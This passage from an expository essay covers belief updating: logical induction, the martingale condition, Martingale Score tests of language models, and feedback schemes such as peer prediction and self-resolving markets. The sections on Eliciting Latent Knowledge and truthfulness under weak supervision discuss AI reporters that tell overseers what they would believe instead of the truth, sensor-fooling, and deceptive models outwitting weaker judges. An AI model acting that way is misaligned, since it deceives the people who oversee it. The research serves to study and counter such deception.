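approaches zero. For example, the credence that some distant digit of pi is a 7 might be 0.1 today. By the later day, the deductive process may have settled the question and moved the credence close to 0 or 1, but its expected value today should be about 0.1.

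We can see why by imagining a contract that pays the price of A_n on the later day. If a share in A_n costs 30 cents today and the contract costs 35, a trader can buy the share and sell the contract. On the later day, the share and the contract are worth about the same, because a logical inductor also learns to estimate its own current credences accurately. The trader can then close both positions and keep about 5 cents. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader's profits would grow without limit. Like the inductor's other guarantees, this one sets no deadline for the gaps to close.

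Exact reflection would be a mistake for some sentences. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "on day f(n), the credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If we suppose a particular credence in L on day f(n), we know whether L is true.

| Supposed later credence in L | Is L true? | Credence in L that reflection requires | Correct credence in L |
|---|---|---|---|
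| 0.4 | Yes | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | No | 0.6 | 0 |

The last two columns differ for every possible later credence, including 0 and 1. A coherent reasoner who understands L must therefore violate reflection, even without drugs or forgetting.

Garrabrant and colleagues show how a logical inductor handles sentences like this. Traders would buy L below 0.5 and sell it above, as with the earlier sentence about its own price. The credence on the later day therefore settles so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on, and L looks like the toss of a fair coin. They compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80 percent at 10 o'clock tomorrow. As the time approaches, your credence moves towards 80 percent, whether it was above or below.

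The inductor's credence in L today is also close to 0.5, so it satisfies the martingale condition for L, even though exact reflection gives the wrong answer for every possible later credence.

Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem keeps what is sensible in reflection by blurring the condition. Instead of asking whether the later credence in A_n is above some number p, it uses a weight that is 0 if the later credence is p or lower, 1 if it exceeds p by at least a small margin, and rises steadily in between. Counting A_n as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem says that

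E_n(A_n × weight) ≥ p × E_n(weight),

apart from an error that shrinks to zero. Roughly, supposing that its later credence in a sentence will be above 0.95, the inductor's credence in that sentence is at least 0.95, however unlikely the sentence now seems.

The later credence in L will be very close to 0.5. If p is 0.49 and the margin is 0.005, the weight is therefore 1 whether that credence is slightly above or slightly below 0.5. The left-hand side is then about 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.49, as the theorem requires. If p is instead 0.5, the later credence can exceed p only very slightly, so the weight is almost zero and so are both sides. Because of the blurring, the theorem does not use the credence in L conditional on the later credence being exactly 0.5, which should be zero.

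These theorems concern the credences that the inductor's program produces when it runs correctly. They give no reason to trust the program's output if the computer is damaged, which would be the equivalent of taking LSQ.

### Beliefs that never move

Someone who has a credence of 0.9 in a false statement and will never change it satisfies the martingale condition, because their expected later credence is also 0.9. They satisfy reflection too, since supposing that their credence will be 0.9 adds nothing to what they already know. Their Brier score for the statement nevertheless stays at 0.81.

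Lewis's argument applies to some, but not all, people who plan to keep their credences fixed. If the first doctor plans to keep a credence of 0.3 after a positive result, a bookmaker can make a sure profit of 12 cents, because the doctor's own credences imply that the result is relevant. But a doctor who thinks the test is worthless, and so has a credence of 0.3 given either result, can condition on the result and still have a credence of 0.3.

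The market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day also satisfies the martingale condition. Its error became apparent only because the deductive process eventually output the sentence.

Coherent people who do respond to evidence can be just as wrong. Suppose an outbreak the first doctor hasn't heard about has infected every patient who comes in. According to the doctor's credences, the test is positive for 0.24 / 0.30 = 80 percent of infected patients. The doctor's average credence after the test will then be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. A colleague who knows about the outbreak can predict this average rise of 0.2, but the doctor expects no change, despite conditioning correctly every time.

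The two expectations differ only because of what the colleague knows. Any coherent starting credences, combined with a plan to condition, satisfy the martingale condition when the expectations are calculated from those same credences. The condition therefore restricts how beliefs may change, but it doesn't rule out any coherent starting credences, even those that assign probability 1 to the wrong world.

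It can still expose real errors. The doctor who moves to 0.8 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one has an expected later credence of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. If 40 percent of the tests are positive, the doctor's records will show an average rise of 0.08, which can be found without knowing whether any patient was infected. The records of the doctor in the outbreak would also show a rise. Either doctor could have done better by expecting the rise, but we can't tell from the rise alone whether the fault is in the starting credences or in the response to evidence.

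Such a check needs many cases, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Good evidence usually raises credences in truths and lowers them in falsehoods, so if we look only at patients who proved to be infected, even a faultless doctor's credences in infection will seem to drift upwards. Opposite errors can also cancel out. If a forecaster's high credences predictably rise and the low ones predictably fall by the same amount, the average change may be zero, but examining the high and low credences separately reveals both patterns.

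Overreaction in both directions is harder to detect. A doctor who moves to 0.75 after a positive result and to zero after a negative one has an expected later credence of 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3, as the martingale condition requires. These later credences violate reflection, because by the doctor's own credences only 60 percent of patients with a positive result are infected. But someone who sees only the doctor's credences before and after each test would need evidence about how many of those patients were infected to tell that 0.75 is too high.

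## Testing language models for predictable changes of belief

To check the martingale condition, we need credences on many questions, before and after some thinking, and these are easy to collect from language models. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) had six models reason about questions step by step, and tested whether a credence at one step predicted which way it would move next.

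### The Martingale Score

The score is the slope of a straight line. The researchers record each starting credence b and the change Δb that follows it, then choose the M and c that make

Δb = M × b + c

fit all the cases as closely as possible. M is the Martingale Score. If it is 0.10, a statement that starts at 0.8 gains on average 0.06 more than one that starts at 0.2. He and colleagues call a positive slope belief entrenchment, because credences tend to move further in the direction they already lean. The slope reveals this pattern even when the average change is zero.

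The forecasting questions came from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, and the contested opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. In a third task, paper review, the model read the abstract and reviews of a paper submitted to a machine learning conference and decided whether to accept it. Another model, usually GPT-4o, acted as a judge and assigned a credence after each step of the reasoning.

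The first six rows of the table show the scores without any special instruction. The last three rows show the six models' average scores under each of three instructions.

| | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
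| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| Average, no instruction | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Average, told to doubt its opinion | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Average, told to defend its opinion | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

These scores are for single steps, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Of the 54 scores behind the table, 51 are positive. The three negative scores all come from paper review by models told to argue only for their existing opinion, although that instruction should produce positive scores. He et al. give an average of 0.086 for paper review, but this seems to ignore the minus signs. The average is 0.057 when they are included.

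The researchers also had two copies of each model debate each other. None of the 18 forecasting scores from these debates clearly differed from zero, but 11 of the 18 paper review scores did, and all 11 were positive.

### What a slope can hide

A model whose credences never change scores zero. A model whose credences all rise by 0.1 also scores zero, even though this violates the martingale condition, because a shift that is the same for every question does not affect the slope.

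Errors in reading the credences also matter, because the starting credence enters the calculation twice, once as b and once, with a minus sign, in Δb. Suppose a model's credence stays at 0.5 but the judge first reads it as 0.6. If the next reading is correct, the credence seems to have fallen by 0.1. If the judge first reads 0.4, it seems to have risen. When such errors are independent of one another and of the true credences, a reasoner with a true slope of zero will appear to have a slope of

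−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true credences + variance of the errors).

With standard deviations of 0.3 for the true credences and 0.1 for the errors, this is −0.01 / 0.10 = −0.10, about as large in magnitude as the positive scores for contested opinions. Random misreading could therefore hide substantial entrenchment but couldn't create any. Some misreading is likely, since GPT-4o's readings correlated at only 0.72 to 0.88 with those of two people and three other models.

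A different error could push the score up. The judge was told to base its credence at each step, including the start, only on the reasoning so far, but it received the whole chain at once and could see how it ended. Suppose a rational credence of 0.5 is about to move to either 0.7 or 0.3, and a judge that has seen the outcome records the starting value as 0.55 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. The higher starting value then comes before a rise and the lower one before a fall, so the slope is positive even though the reasoner did nothing wrong. Showing the judge one step at a time would prevent this.

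The judge was also instructed to give its own probability, as an independent observer. The scores may therefore partly measure how much the reasoning persuaded GPT-4o.

### Entrenchment or learning?

The Martingale Score is a more demanding test than the martingale condition because it uses what happened across a set of real questions rather than what a reasoner expects. It is like checking the records of the doctor who hadn't heard about the outbreak.

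It also means that a positive score needn't be a sign of entrenchment. A cautious forecaster might give 0.6 to a group of statements of which 90 percent are true, and 0.4 to a group of which 10 percent are true. As good evidence comes in, the first group's credences will mostly rise and the second group's will mostly fall, so the forecaster will get a positive score for learning. Credences alone aren't enough to tell this case from entrenchment.

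He and colleagues therefore needed labels to show that their score tracks accuracy. They compared the size of the score with the Brier score for each combination of model, instruction and style of reasoning. In forecasting, larger Martingale Scores went with worse Brier scores. For step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. A Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. This is evidence against the innocent explanation, at least for these models, which are all now more than a year old.

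The same relationship did not appear within paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy guide to quality. The models scored highest on the contested opinions, which had no labels, so only the analogy with forecasting suggests that their judgment got worse there.

Good evidence should usually make a forecaster more confident, so growing confidence isn't a fault in itself. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks the credences of two AI forecasters, DeepForecaster-PPO and DeepForecaster-GRPO, as they research questions. Both grew more confident between their first and last recorded credences. Over the same period, DeepForecaster-PPO's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 on 229 questions from one benchmark and from 0.177 to 0.147 on 126 questions from another.

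### Overreacting to experimental results

The models in He and colleagues' experiments mostly had only their own reasoning to respond to. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive new data. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, searched for the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions in seven datasets of real results. In each round, a model proposed a batch of experiments and saw the results. A judge estimated from the model's reasoning how likely the model thought each option was to be part of the best combination.

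Akke and colleagues corrected the Martingale Score for the misreading problem, which would otherwise make even a rational reasoner seem to overreact. The corrected scores were still negative in every round. High credences tended to fall and low ones to rise, which suggests that the models gave too much weight to the latest results and too little to their earlier beliefs.

A second measure, excess movement, pointed the same way. It compares the squared change in a credence p with the fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p). The two are equal on average for anyone who satisfies the martingale condition. For example, the doctor whose credence of 0.3 will become 0.6 with probability 0.4 and 0.1 with probability 0.6 expects a squared change of

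0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06,

and expects uncertainty to fall from 0.21 to 0.15, which is also 0.06. The models' credences moved more than their uncertainty fell, especially after the first batch of results.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of He and colleagues. A person can become more convinced of an opinion when thinking alone, then abandon it too quickly when new data arrive. The two groups also tested different models on very different tasks, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the opposite signs.

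### Answering the same question many times

An earlier paper, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), tested whether models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. Suppose a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the next patient's result directly, or it could first invent results for other patients. Invented results provide no new information, so the two predictions should agree on average. In tests of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data, the predictions agreed when the model had invented only a few results but diverged over longer sequences. Falck and colleagues concluded that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian.

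In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer one question 100 times in a list, in proportions that reflected its uncertainty. A model with a credence of 0.7 in answer B should write "B" on about 70 lines. The researchers could calculate the probability of each letter directly from the model, so they didn't need a judge. On average, these probabilities should be the same on every line. In Llama-3.1-8B, they shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

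Kim and colleagues reduced this drift in two ways, neither of which used the right answers. In the first, they asked the question normally a few times and put the resulting "seed" answers in the prompt. In the second, they trained the model to make its early predictions match its own later ones. The table shows how each method affected Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, followed by its Brier score on Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

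| | General knowledge | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 61.2%, 0.56 | 80.5%, 0.30 | 78.0%, 0.35 |
| List without seeds | 46.0%, 0.62 | 62.6%, 0.52 | 50.0%, 0.64 |
| List with five seeds | 61.2%, 0.51 | 80.7%, 0.33 | 78.0%, 0.43 |
| Training and five seeds | 62.2%, 0.51 | 80.5%, 0.29 | 77.0%, 0.33 |

Without seeds, the beliefs the model settled on were much less accurate than its direct answers. The request for a random-looking list may have confused it. This complicates measuring a model's credences, because the model seemed to have quite different beliefs about the same questions depending on how the researchers asked.

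Training with five seeds slightly improved the Brier scores on all three sets compared with direct questions, but barely changed accuracy. The same training made the Brier score of another model, OLMo-3-7B, slightly worse on two of the three sets. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilizes beliefs whether or not they are true.

### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Better updating led to more accurate answers in an experiment by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops are fixed but unknown to the model. A simple program called the Bayesian assistant does the same task, using Bayes' rule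 to update its credences about those preferences exactly.

The researchers compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B from earlier work by Linlu Qiu and others. One had learned to copy the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other had learned from the users' real choices. The version that learned from the assistant agreed with it 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version that learned from users. The original model agreed with the assistant about a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

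More surprisingly, the version trained on the assistant's guesses was also better at picking the flight the user wanted. The same was true of versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. A likely reason is that users' early choices often depend on preferences they haven't yet revealed. A model trained on those choices has to learn from answers that nobody could have worked out from the evidence so far, while the assistant's recommendation is always the best guess from that evidence.

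This success depended on the assistant having a good model of its users. It assumed that their choices reflected fixed preferences, and by the fifth round it picked the right flight 81 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced three of a user's choices with random ones, its accuracy fell to 42 percent, even though it still updated by the same rule.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained probes to read the models' credences about each user's preferences from the models' activations, then entered these credences into the assistant's formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on the assistant's guesses, the resulting recommendations matched the assistant's 86 percent of the time, barely better than the 84 percent for the model's own recommendations. For the model trained on real choices, agreement rose from 69 to 78 percent. That model's activations apparently contained information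 about users that its recommendations didn't fully reflect, so the recommendations alone would underestimate what it had learned.

To test whether the models used these credences, the researchers altered the activations to represent a different preference, such as a strong liking for short flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed in the cases where it should and stayed the same in the others. The Gemma version trained on the assistant's guesses scored 77 percent, and the version trained on real choices scored 52 percent. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50 percent. Qwen scored close to chance even after training on the assistant's guesses, so the internal account may not apply to every model.

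### Updating in newer models

Recent models can follow Bayes' rule very well when the problem is precisely defined. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein families with made-up names so that models couldn't rely on memory. They fixed the starting probabilities and generated experimental results from known distributions, so they could calculate the correct credences. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first, but modern reasoning models found the correct credences exactly and remained consistent over more than ten results. When the reasoning models could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

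In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns of a conversation. The larger models did better, but their updates matched the Bayesian answer only occasionally.

Biases also appear when the evidence consists of statements rather than numbers. *DERELAB* (2026) tests models, including Gemma-4-E4B, on puzzles about general rules and their exceptions, where new information may conflict with an earlier conclusion. It finds statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type.

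The order of the evidence has little effect on the final credences of some of the strongest models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) presents the same scientific findings in different orders and measures how much more a finding affects the final credence when it comes first. The typical effect would move a credence of 0.50 to about 0.515 for GPT-5.6 Sol and to about 0.53 for Claude Opus 5. Both are close to the Bayesian ideal of no effect. But a model that gave every finding twice the weight it deserves could also show no order effect.

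## What could supply feedback on empirical questions

A logical inductor gets its facts from its deductive process, which Garrabrant and colleagues picture as a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database that grows daily. This database is an excellent source of feedback. If the axioms are true, so is everything in it, though an inductor would learn from a false axiom just as readily. The database can cover every theorem, and its main drawback is that nobody knows when a particular proof will arrive.

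A proof cannot show whether it rained in Lisbon yesterday, so feedback on questions like this has to come from something else. There are several possible sources, and they differ in how accurate they are, how much they cover and how soon their feedback arrives.

### Camera images as sentences

Logical induction doesn't require sentences to be about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the simplest statements, which combine with "and", "or" and "not" to form all the others, could represent the bits of a webcam image. One might mean that a certain pixel is bright at noon today. The deductive process would release each bit once the camera had recorded it. If other simple statements were about arithmetic, a single inductor could learn about the world and mathematics together. Garrabrant and colleagues left the details to later work.

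One of their theorems indicates how good such an inductor's predictions could be by comparing it with an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. If a computer runs a program chosen by coin tosses, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string of bits x. A program n bits long has probability 1/2^n of being chosen, so strings that a short program can produce get high probabilities. Theorists call M the universal semimeasure ("semi" because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities can sum to less than 1).

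Now take a series of statements that the axioms don't mention, such as the camera bits, and write P_∞ for the credences that a logical inductor eventually settles on. There is a constant C, greater than zero, such that for every finite string x,

P_∞(x) > C × M(x).

This property, called domination, limits the total cost of a predictor's mistakes. Suppose the real chance of each bit, given the earlier ones, follows a rule Q that a program could calculate. M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Q gives it, and therefore so does P_∞. Say that the fraction for P_∞ is 1/1,024. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the penalties for the separate bits therefore add up, and

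total penalty for P_∞ − total penalty for Q ≤ log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits,

whether the string has a hundred bits or a billion. Solomonoff's error bound follows from this. If we square the gap between the two predictions for each bit, the squares have an expected total of at most about 3.5. We should therefore expect fewer than 350 gaps larger than 0.1, although there is no limit on how late they can come.

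An inductor reaches these credences only in the limit of infinite time, and no program can compute them. A reasoner with a camera needs credences it can use on day 100. Another theorem partly helps. If we condition a logical inductor's credences for each day n on the first n sentences of a list, the result is still a logical inductor, with the listed sentences as extra axioms. But the theorem requires a list that an efficient program can generate, and no program can generate an endless record of genuine coin tosses. A deductive process can't supply that record either, because it is defined to be computable. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a footnote and add that one could build an inductor that receives one random bit a day.

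This gap in the theory may be fairly easy to close. A program can contain any finite recording, so the reasoner can always condition on what it has seen so far. The algorithm uses only the sentences released up to the current day, and a camera could supply those. Some proofs would need changes because their traders recompute what the deductive process has released, and would have to read the recording instead.

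### A diamond or a photograph of one

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine a vault in which an AI system protects a diamond. The owner watches the diamond through a camera, and the system has learned to predict what the camera will show after each of its actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The camera images would look the same as if the diamond were still there, so even predicting them perfectly would not settle whether it was.

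Suppose the owner starts with a credence of 0.99 that the diamond is in the vault and 0.01 that the camera is filming a picture. Both possibilities give every new image the same probability, so conditioning leaves the credences unchanged, however long the recording. Someone who started with the two credences reversed would never change their mind either. Both can predict the images perfectly, so Solomonoff's bound gives no reason to prefer either view.

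The owner could add a scale under the diamond, which would expose a thief who left only a picture. A thief who also left a piece of glass of the right weight would escape detection by both instruments. Each new sensor rules out some ways of faking the diamond's presence, but a capable enough intruder or AI system may find another that produces all the expected readings.

The system might well represent internally whether the diamond is really there. To predict what the camera will show when somebody reaches for the diamond, it has to keep track of whether there is anything to pick up. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. Training on images rewards the system for having this knowledge but not for reporting it.

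### Forecasts that somebody can check later

Some facts that no instrument can show today become easy to observe later. A forecaster can then compare old credences with the outcomes and correct them. Brier's table of rain forecasts, for example, shows a forecaster which probabilities to lower. Such records showed that DeepForecaster-PPO became more accurate as its confidence grew.

Logical inductors also learn from such records. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient method can work out the earlier answers in a sequence of questions before the inductor has to assign a credence to the next one, the average difference between the inductor's credences and the truth values shrinks to zero. The same holds for any infinite subsequence that an efficient method can pick out, provided the feedback still arrives in time.

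"Logical Induction" illustrates what can go wrong without timely feedback with a series of sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a group are all true if a certain digit of pi is even and all false if it is odd. The digits are too distant for anyone to calculate in time, so the right credence in each sentence is 0.5. But after a group of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences that the reasoner has ever rated at 0.5 are true, and after a larger group of false ones, nearly all are false. The reasoner has made no mistake, yet its record almost always looks badly calibrated. Real forecasting records have a milder form of this problem. If 200 questions all depend on whether a war breaks out, we learn little more from their answers than from a single answer.

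A forecaster's good record on questions that resolve may not carry over to questions that never will, because the two sets of questions usually differ. Suppose a court is deciding which suspects to jail before trial, and a forecaster gives each of 1,000 suspects a 0.3 chance of committing another crime if released. The judge releases 600 who seem calm in the courtroom, which the forecaster can't see, and 180 of them commit another crime. That is exactly 30 percent, so the forecaster's record is perfectly calibrated. If 60 percent of the other 400 would have committed another crime if released, the forecasts for them were much too low, but the error can't be found in the record because it covers only the suspects who were released.

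*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives a similar warning about policy. A market might forecast how many people will die with and without a health measure, and cancel the bets on whichever option the government doesn't choose. The forecast death toll could be higher with the measure even if the measure saves lives, because governments may adopt it only when many people are already dying. The forecasts could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still mislead anyone who wanted to know the measure's effect.

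### Learning what the judge will say

People can judge far more questions than future events will settle, and they can do so immediately. But a reasoner that learns from a judge's verdicts learns to predict those verdicts, which can be wrong. Suppose a judge is right about 90 of every 100 statements and wrong about the other 10 because of a single misconception. The table compares two reasoners that are certain of all their answers.

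| | Average squared error against the verdicts | Average squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner that believes the truth | 0.10 | 0 |
| Reasoner that predicts the judge | 0 | 0.10 |

Training on the judge's verdicts favours the reasoner that copies the judge's misconception. If the judge instead made random mistakes 10% of the time, the best strategy would be to give a credence of 0.9 to each true statement and 0.1 to each false one, and rounding these numbers would recover the truth. Predictable mistakes are therefore much more harmful than random ones, and a more capable reasoner can predict more of them.

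Christiano and colleagues worked through this problem for the vault. Suppose the owner trains a second program, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter might translate what the AI system represents about the vault, or it might work out what a person watching the images would believe. If the owner labels only cases where people can see what has happened, either kind of reporter would answer all of them correctly. The two kinds would disagree about the thief's picture, but the owner would confidently mislabel that case. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways of training a reporter to translate honestly, and for each one they could describe a case where it might fail.

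More capable judges aren't always available. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that language models did worse than random guessing when judging deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because a small, simple program can reject a bad proof however clever its author is.

### Hints instead of verdicts

False verdicts do the most damage when a reasoner treats them as settled. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a way of learning that doesn't require certainty about anything. Someone who glimpses a piece of cloth by candlelight might raise their credence that it is green from 0.3 to 0.7, without being able to state exactly what they saw. Suppose their credence that the cloth will sell tomorrow is 0.4 if it is green and 0.8 if it isn't. Jeffrey's rule keeps these two conditional credences fixed and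 changes only their weights:

before: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68

after: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52.

The AI researcher Abram Demski has suggested that a teacher could train an AI system in a similar way. The teacher would give virtual evidence, which multiplies the system's odds on a statement by some number without asserting any facts. For example, a hint that a conjecture looks promising might triple its odds from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the system's credence from 0.2 to 0.43. Teachers could also give hints about abstract matters, such as how to think about a problem. Solomonoff's predictor, which learns only from a stream of observations, has no obvious way to use such advice.

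Hints are easier to undo than assertions. If the system later finds evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the conjecture is false than if it is true, its credence in the conjecture falls from 0.43 to below 0.01. If it had conditioned on the conjecture itself, its credence would be 1, and further conditioning could not lower it.

A traditional Bayesian might object that the system could condition on the fact that the teacher gave a hint. Demski answers that it would then need a detailed model of the teacher and of everything that could distort the message. Avoiding that model is convenient, but somebody still has to choose how much a hint changes the odds. Tripling them is right only if the teacher gives such hints three times as often for true conjectures as for false ones, and hearing the same hint again shouldn't triple them again. To learn how much a teacher's hints should change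 the odds, we need to know how earlier ones turned out.

### Paying for agreement

Agreement between independent witnesses can be good evidence, but only if they report what they really think. Economists have designed payments to encourage this when nobody can check the answers. Qiu and colleagues apply one such method, peer prediction, to language models. It scores one participant's answer by how much it helps an "expert", which may be a much weaker model, to predict another participant's answer:

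score = log Pr(other answer | this answer) − log Pr(other answer).

The expert earns a reward for accurate predictions. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and two participants each independently form the right opinion 80 percent of the time. If both are honest, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The table shows a participant's expected score, using natural logarithms, when the expert assumes everyone is honest.

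| Participant | Other participant | Chance of agreement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always says yes | Honest | 50% | −0.07 |
| Reverses every answer | Honest | 32% | −0.21 |
| Reverses every answer | Reverses every answer | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always says yes | Always says yes | 100% | 0.31 |

A participant who lies alone does worse. Two who always say yes do very well at first, but the expert can earn more by learning to expect a yes every time. Then neither answer helps it predict the other, and both participants score zero. The familiar problem of reversal remains even with money at stake. If both participants reverse their answers, those answers are just as useful for predicting each other, so the expert has no similar incentive to counter this.

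Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if all the participants and experts start with the same credences about how people's answers are related. In an equilibrium, nobody expects to gain by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward, though another may give the same reward, as the reversed answers show. Since people and models rarely share starting credences, Qiu and colleagues also prove a version for large groups whose starting credences come from the same population. With four possible answers and moderate variation between the participants, their formula can require nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1, with 95 percent probability.

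"Honest" here means reporting one's own opinion, which may be false. Qiu and colleagues reply in part that a participant who knows more can often predict the mistakes of those who know less, but not the reverse. For example, someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. An informed answer could therefore score well even when most participants give a different one, provided that the expert can use it to predict their mistakes.

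In their experiments, they took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive, and trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Peer prediction also worked better than using the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. Surprisingly, it resisted deception better as the gap in size between expert and participants grew. But the participants in the training experiment were four copies of the same model, so mistakes that all the copies shared could still get high scores.

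### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues use a similar idea to build a market for questions that nobody will ever be able to check. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a new probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the truth. A trader who moved the probability from p to q receives

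r log(q / p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

A trader who moved a market's forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.17 if the last forecast is 0.8 and loses 0.26 if it is 0.3.

Paying each trader for matching the next one would be simpler, but it would reward exaggeration. If two traders agree on 0.6, each has a logarithmic score of −0.67, while two who agree on 0.9 each score −0.33. A trader who could influence the next one would therefore do better by sounding certain. To prevent this, the market pays its last few traders a flat fee, so that many forecasts separate each trader paid for accuracy from the last forecast, which determines that trader's pay. By the formula of Srinivasan and colleagues, 21 later traders whose private information is right 80 percent of the time would keep one trader's expected influence on the last forecast below a percentage point. If their information is right only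 60 percent of the time, it takes 149.

Under these conditions, honest forecasting is an equilibrium if the traders are rational, share the same starting credences and have information that is independent given the truth. There are two other equilibria: one where everyone gives the same forecast whatever they know, which pays nothing, and one where everyone swaps yes and no. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these two less plausible. They also say that the design's greatest need is for experiments, since tests of related schemes have had mixed results.

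*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, is more sceptical. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75 percent of the outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the bets at the final prices. However, the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so the market's accuracy is not clear evidence that self-resolving markets work. Without that expectation, according to the review, such a market is a bubble with no underlying value. This criticism seems too strong for the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which honesty is an equilibrium. But an equilibrium gives people a reason to be honest only if they expect everyone else to be honest, while a real outcome would give them a reason regardless.

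A few real outcomes can be more useful than an elaborate scheme that uses none. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's work. A teaching assistant checks some of the grades and rewards students who agree with the assistant's grade, while students whose grades aren't checked get a fixed reward. Suppose careful grading takes a student effort worth $1 and raises the chance of agreeing from 50 to 90 percent. With a $50 bonus for agreement, the assistant needs to check only slightly more than one grade in 20 to make the effort worthwhile. Gao and colleagues showed that this method gives stronger incentives than many peer prediction schemes, and needs fewer checks than those schemes do when they also use an assistant.

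### Learning from what pays

A reasoner that acts gets feedback without needing a judge, because some actions turn out better than others. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for such reasoners. An agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives one between 0 and 1. It never learns the rewards the other options would have given.

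The standard judges the agent against a set of hypotheses, usually all those that a computer can work out quickly. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

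Suppose a farmer chooses each year between a crop that always pays 0.6 and a new crop that has a 70 percent chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays nothing. One hypothesis recommends the new crop and promises 0.69. The new crop averages 0.7, slightly more than promised, so the farmer can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must eventually estimate at least 0.69. But the farmer's estimates can't exceed the real rewards on average, so the farmer must earn an average of at least about 0.69, which means planting the new crop at least 90 percent of the time. A hypothesis that promises 0.699 raises this to 99 percent. If a hypothesis promises 0.9 for the new crop, the reward falls short by an average of 0.2 per test, so the farmer may reject the hypothesis but must still test it from time to time.

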